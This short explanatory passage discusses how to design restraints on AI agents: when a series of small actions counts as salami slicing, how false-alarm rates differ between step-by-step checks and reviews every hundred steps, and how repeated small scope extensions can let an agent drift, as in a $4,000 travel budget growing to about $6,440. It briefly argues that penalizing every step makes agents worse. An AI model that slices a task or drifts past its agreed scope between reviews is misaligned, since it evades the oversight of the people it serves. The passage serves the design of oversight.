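A series of small actions counts as salami slicing only if the responder would have refused the combined result. A user who asked for a website has already agreed to the large change that building it involves. A restraint should therefore count side effects outside the agreed task, but not edits to the website. Penalizing every change or step would make the agent worse at the job without necessarily making it safer.

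False alarms are still a problem. If a check wrongly stops one harmless step in a thousand, a task with a thousand steps has a 63 percent chance of at least one needless interruption. If the system instead reviews the work every hundred steps and wrongly stops it in 1 percent of those reviews, the chance falls to just under 10 percent. But the agent can then take up to a hundred steps before anyone notices a problem. The longer interval suits edits that are easy to undo but would be reckless for payments.

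Agreement at the start also works poorly when nobody knows what the task will involve. Someone investigating a software fault may discover on the third day that the problem is in another system. OpenAI allows for this by letting the agent ask for a wider scope, but a series of small extensions can become slicing or drift. If the London traveller approves five increases of 10 percent each, the $4,000 budget becomes about $6,440. Each increase looks small next to the previous budget, so the assistant should show the original $4,000 beside every new figure.
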